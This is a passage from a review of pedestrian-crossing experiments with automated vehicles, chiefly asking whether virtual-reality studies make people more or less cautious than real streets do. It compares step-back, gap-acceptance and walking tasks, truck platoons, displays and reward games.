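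People moved differently when they crossed with a second person. Within pairs, standing farther from the car affected how long people waited and how they looked at it. The second result is more secure because Feng and colleagues randomly assigned where each person stood. But every participant completed 12 trials alone before the six in pairs, and the car gave way in all of them. Some of the difference between crossing alone and crossing in pairs may therefore come from practice with a car that always stopped.

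Alam, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *You'll Never Walk Alone*, gained more control by making the second pedestrian a motionless avatar. Fifty people stood at a virtual kerb with the avatar 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 m away, either between them and the approaching car or on their far side. The car came at 50 km/h. In half of the 40 trials, it started braking 43 m from the first person it would reach and stopped 3 m short. Half of the trials used a cyan light bar on the bumper, which glowed steadily while the car was driving on and changed to a moving pattern when the car began to yield. Participants never stepped into the road, but held down a trigger whenever they felt it would be unsafe to start crossing.

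Participants felt safer when the car yielded, and safer still when it yielded with the display on. They said their distance from the other person had only a modest influence, which depended on whether they could see the avatar. Alam and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on making it clear that the car is yielding, but also test displays with other people present. They add that a display should describe what the car is doing and not promise that it is safe to cross, because the car cannot guarantee what other traffic will do. Feng and colleagues also note that some researchers think instructions such as "WALK" are suitable only for a lone pedestrian.

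The avatar had only a weak effect, but it never moved, so participants could not follow it into the road. Other people may matter more than this result suggests. Feng and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which pairs of real participants, facing ordinary virtual traffic on large screens, often crossed through the same gap without being told to. If one person misreads a signal, another may follow without having seen the signal at all.

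In both experiments, the yielding car stopped before it reached either pedestrian, so a person who wrongly took the signal as their own would still have been safe. They would be in danger if the car lit up for someone further along and passed them first. The failed light in Leeds looked like this to the participant, but there was no second pedestrian in view whose presence might have explained the light. An experiment that added one could show whether people look for the person a signal is meant for before they step out.

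Safety is a weaker reason for using virtual reality in these two studies than in the others. Alam and colleagues' participants stayed on the pavement, and Feng and colleagues' car was slow and always stopped, so a careful team could run either study on a test track. In virtual reality, the researchers could keep the car's approach the same while changing only the distance between two people. The combined experiment would be too dangerous with a real car, because the car would have to drive past someone who might step out.

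### Gaps in a line of trucks

Automated trucks may travel in platoons, lines of vehicles linked by radio so that they can drive close together. If the first truck stops for a pedestrian, the others must too, which wastes fuel and time. Operators therefore have a reason to keep a platoon moving, and pedestrians have to decide whether to cross between the trucks.

*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), by a different team with the same lead researcher, surveyed 603 people about this online. Participants watched a video made in virtual reality from the viewpoint of someone at the kerb of a single-lane road. Nine trucks, each 9.5 m long, passed at 20 km/h, with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 s, and participants pressed a button when they would cross. The average gap they accepted was 5.35 s. About 10% accepted 3 s or less, and five people (0.82%) accepted 2 s.

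Ye and colleagues compare the average with 4 s in an earlier virtual-reality experiment with automated cars, and attribute the difference to the size of the trucks. The two experiments also differed in method and participants, so the comparison is not controlled. The gaps only grew, seemingly in whole seconds, so a person willing to accept 4.2 s would have had to wait for a gap of 5 s. That alone could add about half a second to the average.

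The team also calls the intervals both "gaps" and "headways". Engineers usually measure a headway from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, so it includes the time the first vehicle takes to pass. A 9.5 m truck takes 1.7 s to pass at 20 km/h. If the intervals were headways in that sense, the average participant had 3.6 s of clear road, and the shortest interval left 0.3 s.

The survey may be more useful for showing what distinguishes cautious people from bold ones. Participants who considered crossing more dangerous waited for longer gaps, and those who said they often broke traffic rules accepted shorter ones. Trust in automated trucks had no direct effect on the accepted gap, but people with more trust saw less risk. In the team's model, perceived risk was 0.17 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of additional trust, and the accepted gap was 0.49 standard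 deviations longer for each standard deviation of additional perceived risk. Through perceived risk, one standard deviation more trust therefore went with a gap 0.08 standard deviations shorter, or about 0.12 s, given that the accepted gaps had a standard deviation of 1.43 s. Participants rated the risk only after choosing a gap, so some may have adjusted their rating to fit their choice.

Ye and colleagues propose signals on the trucks, public education, and footbridges or underpasses in busy areas. They also recommend keeping the gaps between trucks on main roads too short to tempt pedestrians, since more than 99% of participants refused a 2 s gap. This proposal depends on the exact refusal rate, which a button press cannot establish. If 1,000 pedestrians a day met a platoon with 2 s gaps and behaved like the participants, eight would step out, although 2 s is too short to walk across an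 ordinary lane. Testing the recommendation on a road would mean waiting to see whether anyone stepped into a gap.

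## Do people take more risks when the street is virtual?

In one experiment that compared virtual and real crossings, people wearing a headset let a car come closer before they judged it too late to cross. In other experiments, people were more cautious on the virtual street or behaved much the same on both. Most of the researchers made sure no car could hit anyone on the real road, so they could not measure the effect of real danger.

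### Deciding without crossing

The safest way to study crossing decisions is to ask people when they would cross without letting them do it. Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, used the step-back method with 30 people, who faced an approaching car and stepped back when crossing no longer seemed safe. They did this on a real road and in a headset, and stepped back later in the headset. Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, report that with the headset on, people stepped back an average of about 2 s before the car arrived, compared with 2.8 s on the real road.

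A pedestrian who needs 2.5 s to cross a lane has 0.3 s to spare if they set off 2.8 s before the car arrives. If they set off only 2 s before, they are still 0.7 m short of the far side when the car reaches them.

In the headset, people also seemed to base their decisions on the car's distance, regardless of its speed, so a faster car would leave them less time to cross. On the real road, they decided by how many seconds away it was. This experiment is the best direct evidence that people are less careful in virtual reality.

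Schneider and colleagues had participants stand beside a lane 4.8 m wide while two cars drove past, 1 to 5 s apart, at a steady 30 or 50 km/h. Participants stepped forward when they would have started to cross between the cars, but went no further. One group of 30 faced real cars on a test track near Munich. Two other groups of 30 saw a virtual copy of the track, one in a CAVE and the other in a headset. Each person judged 20 gaps.

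| | Test track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps accepted | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| Unsafe crossings, as a share of accepted gaps | 3.8% (11) | 11.5% (31) | 2.8% (6) |
| Unsafe crossings, as a share of all gaps offered | about 1.8% | about 5.2% | about 1.0% |
| Later start than on the track, for a 3 s gap | – | 0.4 to 0.5 s | 0.4 s |

A crossing counted as unsafe if the person, walking at their usual speed, would still have been in the car's path when it arrived. By this measure, people in the CAVE took the most risk and people wearing the headset took the least.

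The CAVE group accepted nearly as many gaps as the track group but started later, which reduced their safety margins. On the track, people often stepped forward before the first car had fully passed, which gained them some time in short gaps. The extra unsafe crossings in the CAVE may therefore come partly from poor timing, not from a greater willingness to take risks. The headset group also started late, but refused more of the gaps where a late start would have been dangerous.

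The participants' ratings do not suggest that they treated the virtual cars as harmless. Both virtual groups rated their decisions to cross as less safe, and a collision as more likely, than the track group did. Most of them said a collision would be at least "dangerous", although no car could touch them. The headset group also rated their behaviour as more cautious than the track group did.

In both virtual settings, people accepted significantly more gaps when the cars were faster. The estimated effect on the track was in the same direction and about two-thirds as large as in the simulators, but it was not statistically significant. The ranges of uncertainty overlap widely, so the acceptance figures don't establish that speed misleads people only in virtual reality, although Schneider and colleagues treat the result as a difference between virtual and real crossings.

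Maruhn, who worked on that experiment, later repeated the task in *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators* (2022). Thirteen people stood on the real test track wearing a headset that showed live video of their surroundings with virtual cars added. They accepted fewer gaps than the people who had faced real cars, and started later. They should have accepted more if knowing that a car is harmless were enough to make people bold. But the headset also blurred distant cars, which could have made them hesitate.

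Another 60 people did the task with a phone in a cardboard viewer, half in a laboratory and half at home, and pressed a button when they would have crossed. They too accepted fewer gaps than the track group and decided later. Maruhn concludes that none of the virtual set-ups has absolute validity.

In five versions of the task, people accepted fewer gaps than on the track, though the overall difference was small in the CAVE. These results are not independent, because they all use the same 30 people on the track as the baseline. If those 30 were unusually bold, every virtual group would look cautious by comparison. The track group was also in Germany, while the CAVE and headset groups were in France, although Schneider and colleagues consider a cultural explanation unlikely.

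Schneider and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhagavathula and colleagues (2018), in which fewer people intended to cross in virtual reality than on a test track. *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety*, a Virginia Tech study that appears to describe the same experiment, reports no statistical difference in people's intention to cross, estimates of distance or perceived risk. Both accounts can be right if the drop was small enough to be due to chance. People judged the car's speed differently in virtual reality, and the study recommends using it only for speeds up to 25 mph (40 km/h).

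### Crossing on foot

In experiments where participants only step forward, they cannot speed up halfway across. In *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool*, Angulo and colleagues (2023) let participants walk across a virtual copy of a crosswalk in Virginia and compared them with pedestrians on the real street. Ye and colleagues, who reviewed crossing studies for their survey on truck platoons, report that this study included 153 pedestrians observed on video and 49 participants in headsets. They describe the headset group as more conservative, with a critical gap of 7 s in virtual reality compared with 5.12 s on the street.

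In their own summary, however, Angulo and colleagues report no significant difference between the median accepted gap on the street (8.05 s) and in virtual reality (8.20 s), and conclude that the simulator reproduces natural crossing behaviour.

The two pairs of figures can both be correct because the median accepted gap and the critical gap measure different things. Someone who would settle for a 5 s gap may get one of 10 s, which is then recorded as the accepted gap. In light traffic, the median therefore depends heavily on which gaps happen to come along. The critical gap also accounts for the gaps people refuse.

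Angulo and colleagues also found that the chance of crossing rose with gap length at a similar rate on the real and virtual streets. In the logistic formula for gap acceptance, k, the steepness of the curve, was therefore similar, but c, the critical gap, differed. If k were 1.5 per second (an invented figure), the chance of crossing in a 6 s gap would be 79% with the real street's critical gap and 18% with the virtual street's. A vehicle designer who relied on the similar medians would miss this difference.

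Participants walked slightly faster in virtual reality (1.57 m/s on average) than on the street (1.48 m/s), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Researchers can also ask observers whether they can tell virtual crossings from real ones. Weng, Mukoya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating a VR System for Collecting Safety-Critical Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, filmed seven jaywalkers with a drone and recorded eight virtual jaywalking paths using a headset. They showed volunteers the paths as a moving red dot among blue rectangles and asked which of two paths looked more real.

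Volunteers picked the real path over the virtual one in 64.5% of 732 pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The researchers nonetheless describe the virtual data as "mostly indistinguishable" from real data. The virtual paths were much more convincing than straight-line paths drawn by a program, which volunteers rejected in favor of real ones in 89.3% of pairs. However, the paths were shown as moving dots, which hide hesitation and head movements, and 15 paths are too few to represent how people jaywalk.

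One volunteer said the fake pedestrians seemed to cross "dangerously close to the vehicles". They may have been less cautious than people on a real street, but the virtual street also had more traffic, with more regular gaps, so they had fewer chances to cross at a safe distance.

Of the 62 people who tried the headset system, some said they were more hesitant than on a real street, while others said they took more risks because they were less afraid of a virtual car. Some felt hurried by cars that behaved unexpectedly. Because opposite changes can cancel out, the group's average could show no difference even if many people had changed their behaviour.

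*Differences in street crossing behavior between virtual and real environments* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. The 179 participants, of various ages, walked normally, walked fast and ran in a real setting, a spacious virtual one and a narrow virtual one. Their speed, stride length and straightness of path differed between the real and virtual settings, but their limb angles did not.

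Zou and colleagues measured how people move, not which gaps they accept, so a larger sample does not settle whether people are less cautious in a virtual street. Their results do affect how far researchers can trust a measured safety margin, because that margin depends on walking speed. In the spacious virtual setting, people kept to a straight line for only about the first 2.8 m. Zou and colleagues recommend limiting the walk to that distance, which is less than the width of an ordinary lane.

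### A real crosswalk and its virtual copy

Martín Serrano and colleagues came closest to staging the same encounter in both real life and virtual reality. They used a crosswalk at the University of Alcalá in Spain, a real automated car and virtual copies of both, with 18 participants aged 24 to 62. Half of the participants had never worn a virtual reality headset, and another third had worn one only once.

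Each person waited with their back to the road and turned round when the car was about 40 m away. Parked cars and plants blocked the view, so the person had to take two or three steps to see the car properly. In a warm-up, the car drove past without stopping. In the next four trials, run in random order, it always stopped, braking gently or more firmly, with its display on or off. When the display was on, it changed from red to green after the car had covered 30% of its braking distance.

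The main measure was the space gap, the distance between the car and the crosswalk when the person decided to cross. The researchers also measured how long people watched the car before deciding, and asked how safe they felt and how aggressive the braking seemed. They considered people more cautious if they had a smaller space gap, waited longer, felt less safe or found the braking more aggressive.

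| Braking | Display | Space gap larger on the real street | Felt safer on the real street | All four measures: more caution in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Firm | Off | 99.3% | 92.2% | 99.7% |
| Gentle | On | 88.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% |
| Firm | On | 77.6% | 28.1% | 26.4% |

The percentages are levels of statistical certainty, not shares of people. Each is 100% minus the p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large in the stated direction if the two settings had the same effect. By these measures, people were clearly more cautious in virtual reality when the display was off, but there was no clear difference in either direction when it was on.

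To get the last column, Martín Serrano and colleagues combined the four p-values by Fisher's method:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄)

For firm braking with the display on, the p-values were 0.224, 0.719, 0.699 and 0.661, which give an X of 5.2. If there were no difference, chance would produce an X at least that large about 74% of the time, so the certainty is 26%.

The method assumes that the four measures are independent, but waiting time and space gap partly measure the same thing, because anyone who waits longer while a car is approaching also decides when it is closer. The two questionnaire answers alone give about 99% certainty for gentle braking with the display off and 95% for firm braking. So the result does not depend entirely on counting a smaller space gap as caution, although the two answers may also be related to each other.

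People also walked more slowly in virtual reality. In the four seconds around the decision to cross, with gentle braking and the display on, they averaged 3.3 strides on the real crosswalk and 2.5 on the virtual one. In all four trials, they looked longer at the virtual car than at the real one while they crossed. Martín Serrano and colleagues suggest that the participants were curious about the virtual car.

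The comparison also casts doubt on relative validity, which headset studies of displays depend on. With gentle braking, the display led people to decide earlier in both virtual reality and the real trials. With firm braking, it did so only in virtual reality. A team that had used only the headset would have concluded that the display helps with both kinds of braking. With 18 people, the real trials could have missed a modest effect, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the display fails on a real street.

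### Why the results clash

The experiments differ in what people did, what the car did and what the researchers counted as caution:

| Study | Real side | Virtual side | What people did | Result in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldstein and Dyszak | Real road, 30 people | Headset, same people | Stepped back when crossing seemed unsafe | Less caution: 2 s before arrival instead of 2.8 s |
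| Schneider and colleagues | Test track, 30 people | CAVE and headset, 30 people each | Stepped forward to accept a gap | Fewer gaps accepted in the headset; more unsafe crossings in the CAVE |
| Maruhn | Same 30 people on the track | Virtual cars on the real track, 13 people; phone viewers, 60 people | Stepped forward or pressed a button | Fewer gaps accepted |
| *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* | Equivalent real setting | Virtual copy | Stated whether they would cross | No significant difference |
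| Angulo and colleagues | Ordinary street, 153 people | Headset, 49 people | Walked across | Longer critical gap, similar median gap |
| Weng and colleagues | Street, 7 filmed jaywalkers | Headset, 8 recorded paths | Walked across | Observers could often tell the difference |
| Martín Serrano and colleagues | Real crosswalk, 18 people | Headset | Walked across in front of a yielding car | More caution with the display off, no clear difference with it on |
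| Zou and colleagues | Real setting, 179 people | Spacious and narrow virtual settings | Walked and ran | Different speed, stride and path; caution not measured |

In both the step-back experiment and the Alcalá study, the car was closer in virtual reality when people made their decision. This counts as less caution in the step-back experiment and more in the Alcalá study, because the cars behaved differently. Suppose a car is 15 m away and a person needs 2.5 s to cross. If the car keeps to 30 km/h, it arrives in 1.8 s and hits them. If it is braking at 0.9 m/s² to stop at the crossing, it has slowed to 19 km/h and will take another 5.8 s to stop. Someone who waits until a yielding car is 15 m away has used the time to check that it is slowing down.

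The results could also depend on whether people step forward or back. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in virtual reality are slow to decide whether to cross. In the step-back method, this slowness looks like risk-taking, because the car keeps getting closer until the person moves. When people have to step forward, it looks like caution, because they start late or miss the gap. The delay of 0.4 to 0.5 s that Schneider and colleagues measured would account for at least half of the 0.8 s difference in the step-back experiment, though this comparison is rough because the equipment and participants were different.

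The car's speed could reverse the result if people judge by distance in a headset and by time on a real road. Suppose, with invented figures, that people want the car to be at least 4 s away on a real road but at least 45 m away in a headset. At 30 km/h, a car takes 5.4 s to cover 45 m, so people look more cautious in the headset than on the road. At 50 km/h, it takes 3.2 s, so they look less cautious. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, the headset and track groups did agree more closely at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, but the researchers did not test faster cars to see whether the order reverses.

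Results also vary with the type of virtual reality display. In Schneider and colleagues' experiment, the headset group accepted fewer gaps than the CAVE group, but Mallaro and colleagues (2017) had found the opposite when they compared a headset with large screens. Two laboratories using different displays could therefore both measure correctly and still reach different conclusions about how virtual streets affect people.

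Most comparisons also test people who are new to the equipment. The 30 pedestrians in *Over time and under pressure*, a virtual-reality experiment, started crossing 31% earlier in their second session than in their first. The caution that Martín Serrano and colleagues found among people with little headset experience might therefore fade with practice.

### The missing baseline

None of these experiments changes the danger while keeping everything else the same, so they cannot show whether people take more risks because a virtual car cannot hurt them.

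On a test track, the cars are real but the researchers remove most of the danger. In the study by Schneider and colleagues, participants never entered the lane. At Alcalá, people walked in front of a real car, but it always yielded and braked gently. A driver was ready to take over, and a supervisor in the back had an emergency stop. *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023) notes that field studies have rarely let participants walk in front of an operating vehicle.

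These comparisons therefore measure the effect of replacing a protected real encounter with a virtual one. People may already be less careful on the track than on an ordinary street, because they trust the researchers to keep them safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that the critical gap is 5 s on a street, 4 s on a track and 4.5 s in a headset. A researcher comparing the headset with the track would find people more cautious in the headset, even though they were less cautious there than on the street.

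Tests could also understate the risks people take on ordinary streets. Participants on Schneider and colleagues' track thought they would take greater risks in real life, while those in the simulators tended to think they would be more careful. The acceptance rates don't support these predictions, since the track group had accepted the most gaps. But people on an ordinary street may be in a hurry, and volunteers on a track don't have that reason to take short gaps.

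Street observation keeps the danger but gives researchers no control over who crosses or why. Suppose half of the people in a neighbourhood need a 7 s gap in traffic to cross and the other half need only 5 s. If most of the cautious half walk to a crossing with a signal, a camera in the middle of the block will mainly film people who need 5 s. Volunteers from the same neighbourhood would include both halves, and all of them would have to cross at the virtual version of that spot. As a group, they would look more cautious than the people on film, even if each of them behaved in the headset as they do outside.

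This could explain part of the difference between 5.12 s and 7 s in Angulo and colleagues' comparison. It could also hide a lack of caution if the volunteers would have needed more than 7 s on the real street.

*Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians’ road crossing* describes a virtual test with traffic and a field test in a quiet area with little traffic. This sensibly protects older participants, who used a walking frame in the virtual test. But the two settings differ in both danger and traffic, so if participants behaved differently in them, researchers could not tell which factor was the cause.

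A team could get closer to the missing baseline by filming pedestrians at an ordinary crossing and then inviting the same people to use a virtual copy of it. This would remove the difference between the two groups of people, but they would still have different reasons for crossing, and the headset would still change what they see. In *Advancing Pedestrian Safety through Simulation*, Krizsik and Sipos (2026) also call for comparisons between simulated behaviour and real-world observation. They write that virtual-reality pedestrian simulations "have proven to be valid", but that their real-world applicability remains largely unexplored. Of the eight studies in their table, only one has a result described as corresponding to the real world.

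### What the evidence supports about under-caution

The comparisons do not support the general claim that people cross less carefully when a car is virtual. Only the step-back experiment's average result clearly supports it, and the extra unsafe crossings in the CAVE may have another explanation. The comparisons do not rule it out either, because the experiments that control the encounter most closely also remove the danger from the real encounter.

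The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that gaps and starting times from a simulator can be wrong in either direction. Engineers therefore cannot correct them with one standard adjustment. For example, adding 0.8 s to every gap from a headset, to match the step-back experiment, would raise Angulo and colleagues' virtual critical gap from 7 to 7.8 s, even further from the 5.12 s on the street.

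Averages can also hide risk-taking by the people most likely to be hit. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of participants need a gap half a second longer in virtual reality than on a street, and the other 10% need one two seconds shorter. The average gap rises by a quarter of a second, so the group looks more cautious, although one person in ten takes much greater risks. This is plausible, since some of Weng and colleagues' users said they were bolder and others said they were more hesitant. The seven people left out of the Leeds experiment on misleading displays may have been such cases, but without watching them on a real street, nobody can tell whether the simulator made them reckless or they cross that way anyway.

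## Why might people behave differently when the danger is not real?

Someone who knows that a virtual car cannot hurt them may take more risks in front of it. A headset also changes how well they see the car, and an experiment changes what they have to do and why they do it. Some of these changes make people look bolder than they would on a street, and others more cautious.

### Knowing that the car is harmless

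Pappas, Rutkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Game and Simulation Design for Studying Pedestrian-Automated Vehicle Interactions*, had five people each spend five minutes crossing intersections in a computer game, using an ordinary screen rather than a headset. Four of the five had said beforehand that they would not cross a real road against the lights. They began carefully, but most took more risks once they saw that nothing happened when a car hit them.

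| Player | Crossings | Safe crossings | Stepped out to see if a car would hit them | Enjoyed it when a car hit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 11 | 11 | No | No |

The graphics stayed the same throughout, so difficulty in seeing the cars would not explain why players grew bolder. Boredom or curiosity about the software might explain it. Pappas and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many risks players took early and late in the session.

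Four of the five players tried to get hit, which shows that some people do this but not how common it is. Even if the five had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Two players also made 19 of the 26 unsafe crossings.

People in headsets gave more varied accounts. Tran and Parker (2024), in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, analysed interviews with 57 people who had walked across virtual streets, 32 in the study of interconnected displays and 25 in a study where two people shared the street. Forty-six said they had crossed much as they would in real life. Eight described real emotions such as fear, particularly when a collision seemed likely. Seven said they had been more relaxed or less alert because nothing could hurt them. These figures count only people who mentioned a reaction, so others may have felt the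 same.

A virtual car can also frighten people into dodging it. In Qi and Menozzi's pilot for *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality*, six of seven volunteers found virtual collisions scary. Four dodged so abruptly that they risked running into a wall or the experimenter. Qi and Menozzi then made the car disappear whenever it came within 5 m of someone.

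But a person may step out because they know the car is harmless, then still flinch or dodge when it gets close. Fear during a near-collision therefore does not show that they chose a gap in traffic as carefully as they would on a real road.

### Fear of real walls

The laboratory also contains real dangers that people in headsets cannot see. At least six of Tran and Parker's participants moved more cautiously because they were afraid of walking into something. Their walking area was 8 m long, and the virtual street took up 7 m of it.

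This fear can change how fast people walk and which gap in traffic they choose. Someone who slows from 1.4 to 1.2 m/s loses 0.4 s of safety margin on a 3.5 m lane. People who expect to walk slowly may also wait for a longer gap. A researcher who records only the gap could think they were afraid of the car when they were afraid of a wall.

### Seeing the car less clearly

People can also misjudge a virtual car without being any more or less willing to take risks. A common headset shows about 16 pixels for each degree of the view, while normal eyesight can distinguish detail roughly four times as fine. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide first appears 56 m away. Its width on the display grows as follows:

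| Time since it appeared | Car at 50 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 pixels | 30 pixels |
| 0.5 s | 34 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 1 s | 40 pixels | 35 pixels |

After half a second, the faster car is 3.5 s away and the slower one 6.2 s away, but their widths on the screen differ by only two pixels. The headset can blend colours at the edges to suggest smaller changes, which may help people a little. Even so, they may find it easier to judge the car's distance than its speed, which could explain why people in the step-back experiment relied on distance when they wore a headset.

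Postuma, de Haan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, suggest that trouble detecting speed may explain the unsafe gaps that some earlier studies found in virtual reality. In Tran and Parker's study of interconnected displays, eight of the 32 participants said they had struggled to judge speeds or safe gaps. Seven thought the cars were too fast, and four felt smaller than in real life, which made the street seem wider. Faster cars and a wider street should make people wait longer, but Tran and Parker report that misjudgements also led to some virtual collisions, so a collision in a headset does not prove that the person was reckless.

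People can take some account of a car's speed on a virtual street. *Pedestrian Behavior in Static and Dynamic Virtual Road Crossing Experiments* (2024) describes a CAVE experiment in which people crossed more often in front of a car travelling at 20 km/h than one travelling at 30 km/h when both started from the same distance.

Headset users also tend to see distances as shorter than they are, which researchers call distance compression. *Cross-Platform Validation of Pedestrian Simulators*, a summary from the German Research Foundation (DFG), mentions experiments on ways to reduce it. The effect on crossing is hard to predict. If everything looked 20% closer together, a car 56 m away and moving at 50 km/h would seem to be 45 m away and moving at 40 km/h, so it would still seem to be 4 s away. But a 3.5 m lane would look only 2.8 m wide, so a person would expect to cross it in 2 s instead of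 2.5 s. People who judged by time would be too bold, while people who judged by the car's distance would be too cautious.

A headset also narrows the field of view. Someone looking straight across the street in a headset with a 90-degree view sees only 45 degrees to each side, so they can't see an approaching car until they turn their head. On a real street, they might notice it from the corner of their eye.

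Postuma and colleagues compared 18 people who had lost half of their visual field through brain injury, 18 with a simulated version of that loss and 18 with normal vision, all wearing headsets. Those with real or simulated loss took longer to cross in some conditions, but the researchers found no difference in the gaps they chose or how often they collided with cars. A narrow view may therefore affect how people walk more than which gap they choose, although groups of 18 could be too small to show a modest effect.

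Better equipment should reduce these problems. Tran and Parker recommend a newer headset with about 30% more pixels than theirs. The increase is only about 13 to 15% in each direction, and the pixels are spread over a wider view, so a distant car would gain less than 30% more detail.

### Walking, stepping or pressing a button

In trials with real cars, participants often gesture, move a slider or take a single step instead of crossing. Qi and Menozzi tested whether this matters by having the same people do two tasks in a headset. In one, people stepped forward at the first moment they would cross and stepped back at the last. In the other, they walked across at the last moment they thought acceptable.

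In the 20 complete sets of results, the shortest gap people would accept was on average more than twice as long when they had to walk, and they reported more stress. The virtual car looked the same in both tasks, so the task itself must have changed their behaviour. To fit a 7 m street into a small room, the software doubled the distance people moved with each step. This should have let them cross in shorter gaps, but they still wanted longer ones.

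People could appear bolder with a real car than with a virtual one simply because they stepped forward on the test track but walked in the headset, so the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of danger.

The CAVE experiment had a different result. One group of 30 people clicked a mouse when they would cross, and another group of 30 walked. Overall, the two groups crossed equally often. The walkers crossed more often in only one condition, when the car started 35 m away at 20 km/h.

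Only the walking task could reveal collisions, and in some conditions a considerable share of crossings ended in one. The set-up may have caused some of them. The car appeared when walkers were 3 m from the kerb, which takes 2.1 s to walk at 1.4 m/s. By the time they reached the kerb, a car that started 25 m away at 20 km/h was only 2.4 s from the crossing, and one that started 30 m away at 30 km/h was only 1.5 s away. Walkers who decided to cross when the car appeared, and did not reconsider at the kerb, would have stepped into the road too late.

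The instructions may explain why the two experiments disagree. Qi and Menozzi asked people to identify the last acceptable moment to cross, and it is easier to choose a late moment when you don't have to walk. In the CAVE, people crossed when they felt safe, so they had less reason to wait that long. The mouse group also came from an earlier experiment with different sound recordings. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction to convert button presses into crossings.

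### Rewards, repetition and play

People on a street usually have somewhere to go, but in a laboratory they may cross the same road dozens of times only because a researcher asked them to. Some teams have tried to give them another reason by adding rewards.

In *Pedestrian Behavior in Virtual Reality*, Schneider, Ratter and Bengler told 36 people in headsets to cross a single lane safely but as fast as possible. Half of them played this as a game in which they earned 15 points for each gold coin they collected on the far side, lost 40 if a car hit them and lost one every five seconds. In *Analysis of the Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Vehicles*, Almeida, Sousa and colleagues (2024) also compared virtual crossings with and without a reward.

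| | Game with coins and points | Reward experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to cross | Accepted gaps 0.57 s shorter | Odds of crossing 2.9 times as high |
| Average walking speed | 0.41 m/s faster | 0.08 m/s faster |
| Safety margin | 0.23 s shorter | 0.27 s longer |
| Collisions | Too few to compare | Fewer |

Odds 2.9 times as high would raise a 20% chance of crossing to 42%. In both experiments, people were more likely to cross when they had something to gain, but only those playing the coin game left themselves less time. Practice may explain this difference. Almeida and colleagues appear to have offered the reward in the second of two blocks of trials, when participants had already learned to time their crossings, whereas Schneider, Ratter and Bengler gave the game and the plain task to different people.

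The coin game should have encouraged patience, because a player who waited three minutes lost only 36 points, fewer than in a collision. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler suggest that players noticed the steady loss of points more than the small chance of a large loss. They also found that people who crossed without coins or points still rated the experience as fairly playful, possibly because they associated headsets with games.

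Repetition has less consistent effects. Qi and Menozzi found no significant change between the first and second halves of their experiment, but each half had only eight encounters. In the earlier experiment with two sessions, people started crossing 31% sooner in the second. They may have been bored, less afraid or better at the task. If they were better at it, they could accept shorter gaps without reducing their safety margin.

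Participants may also try to please the researcher. Four of Tran and Parker's participants were more careful because they knew they were in an experiment and did not want risky behaviour to affect the results. Wanting to please the researcher could also make people bolder if they think they are supposed to cross. Other participants edged towards the kerb to find out whether the car would notice them, although its movements were fixed in advance. This could look like risk-taking in the data, but on a real street it can be a sensible way to signal a car to stop.

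### Feeling present without feeling in danger

A person can feel that they are standing on a virtual street and still know that its cars cannot injure them. A high score for presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, therefore does not prove that people behaved naturally, though researchers sometimes treat it as a sign that they did. One of Tran and Parker's participants felt "fully immersed" but could still tell the virtual world from the real one. In the study of interconnected displays, people rated their general sense of presence 5.7 out of 7 on average, but realism only 3.5. The realism score is low partly because one question asked whether the virtual world seemed more real than the real one.

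The coin-game experiment is stronger evidence that presence and caution are separate. In half of the trials, participants also had to listen to a series of numbers and repeat each one after hearing the next. This extra task reduced their presence scores but had no measurable effect on how they crossed. The game changed how they crossed without significantly changing their presence scores, which were, if anything, higher when the game's large gold coin was on the pavement.

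Qi and Menozzi also found that participants who felt more present tended to report less stress and to accept shorter gaps when they walked across. Only 18 people completed the presence questionnaire, so the pattern may be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if presence made people careful or could be used to measure caution.

The questionnaires partly explain this, because they cover things like how natural the interaction seemed and how well people could concentrate. Someone playing a game can rate both highly. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler cite an earlier study in which people gave similar presence scores to a real place and its virtual copy. A questionnaire that barely distinguishes the two is unlikely to show whether people believe a car could kill them.

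Low presence can still be a sign that something is wrong with the simulator. A team that wants to know whether participants considered the danger should ask them directly, for instance whether they thought about injury before stepping out. Even then, participants may not know what influenced them.

### Do the remedies restore caution?

The easiest remedy is to tell people to be careful. In *Hacking Nonverbal Communication Between Pedestrians and Vehicles in Virtual Reality*, Schmidt, Terwilliger and colleagues (2019) told 22 people in headsets to avoid any risk they would not take with real cars, and also to act as if they were in a hurry and cross "rather sooner than later". In 263 trials where the car's movements left a chance to cross, people crossed in front of it about 82% of the time, and four trials ended in a collision.

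The small number of collisions is weak evidence that the instruction worked, because most of the cars were at least 8 s away and Schmidt and colleagues had no comparison group without the instruction. People who follow the instruction act as cautiously as they think they would on a street, which may differ from what they actually do there. They are also asked to hurry, so each person has to decide how to balance haste against caution.

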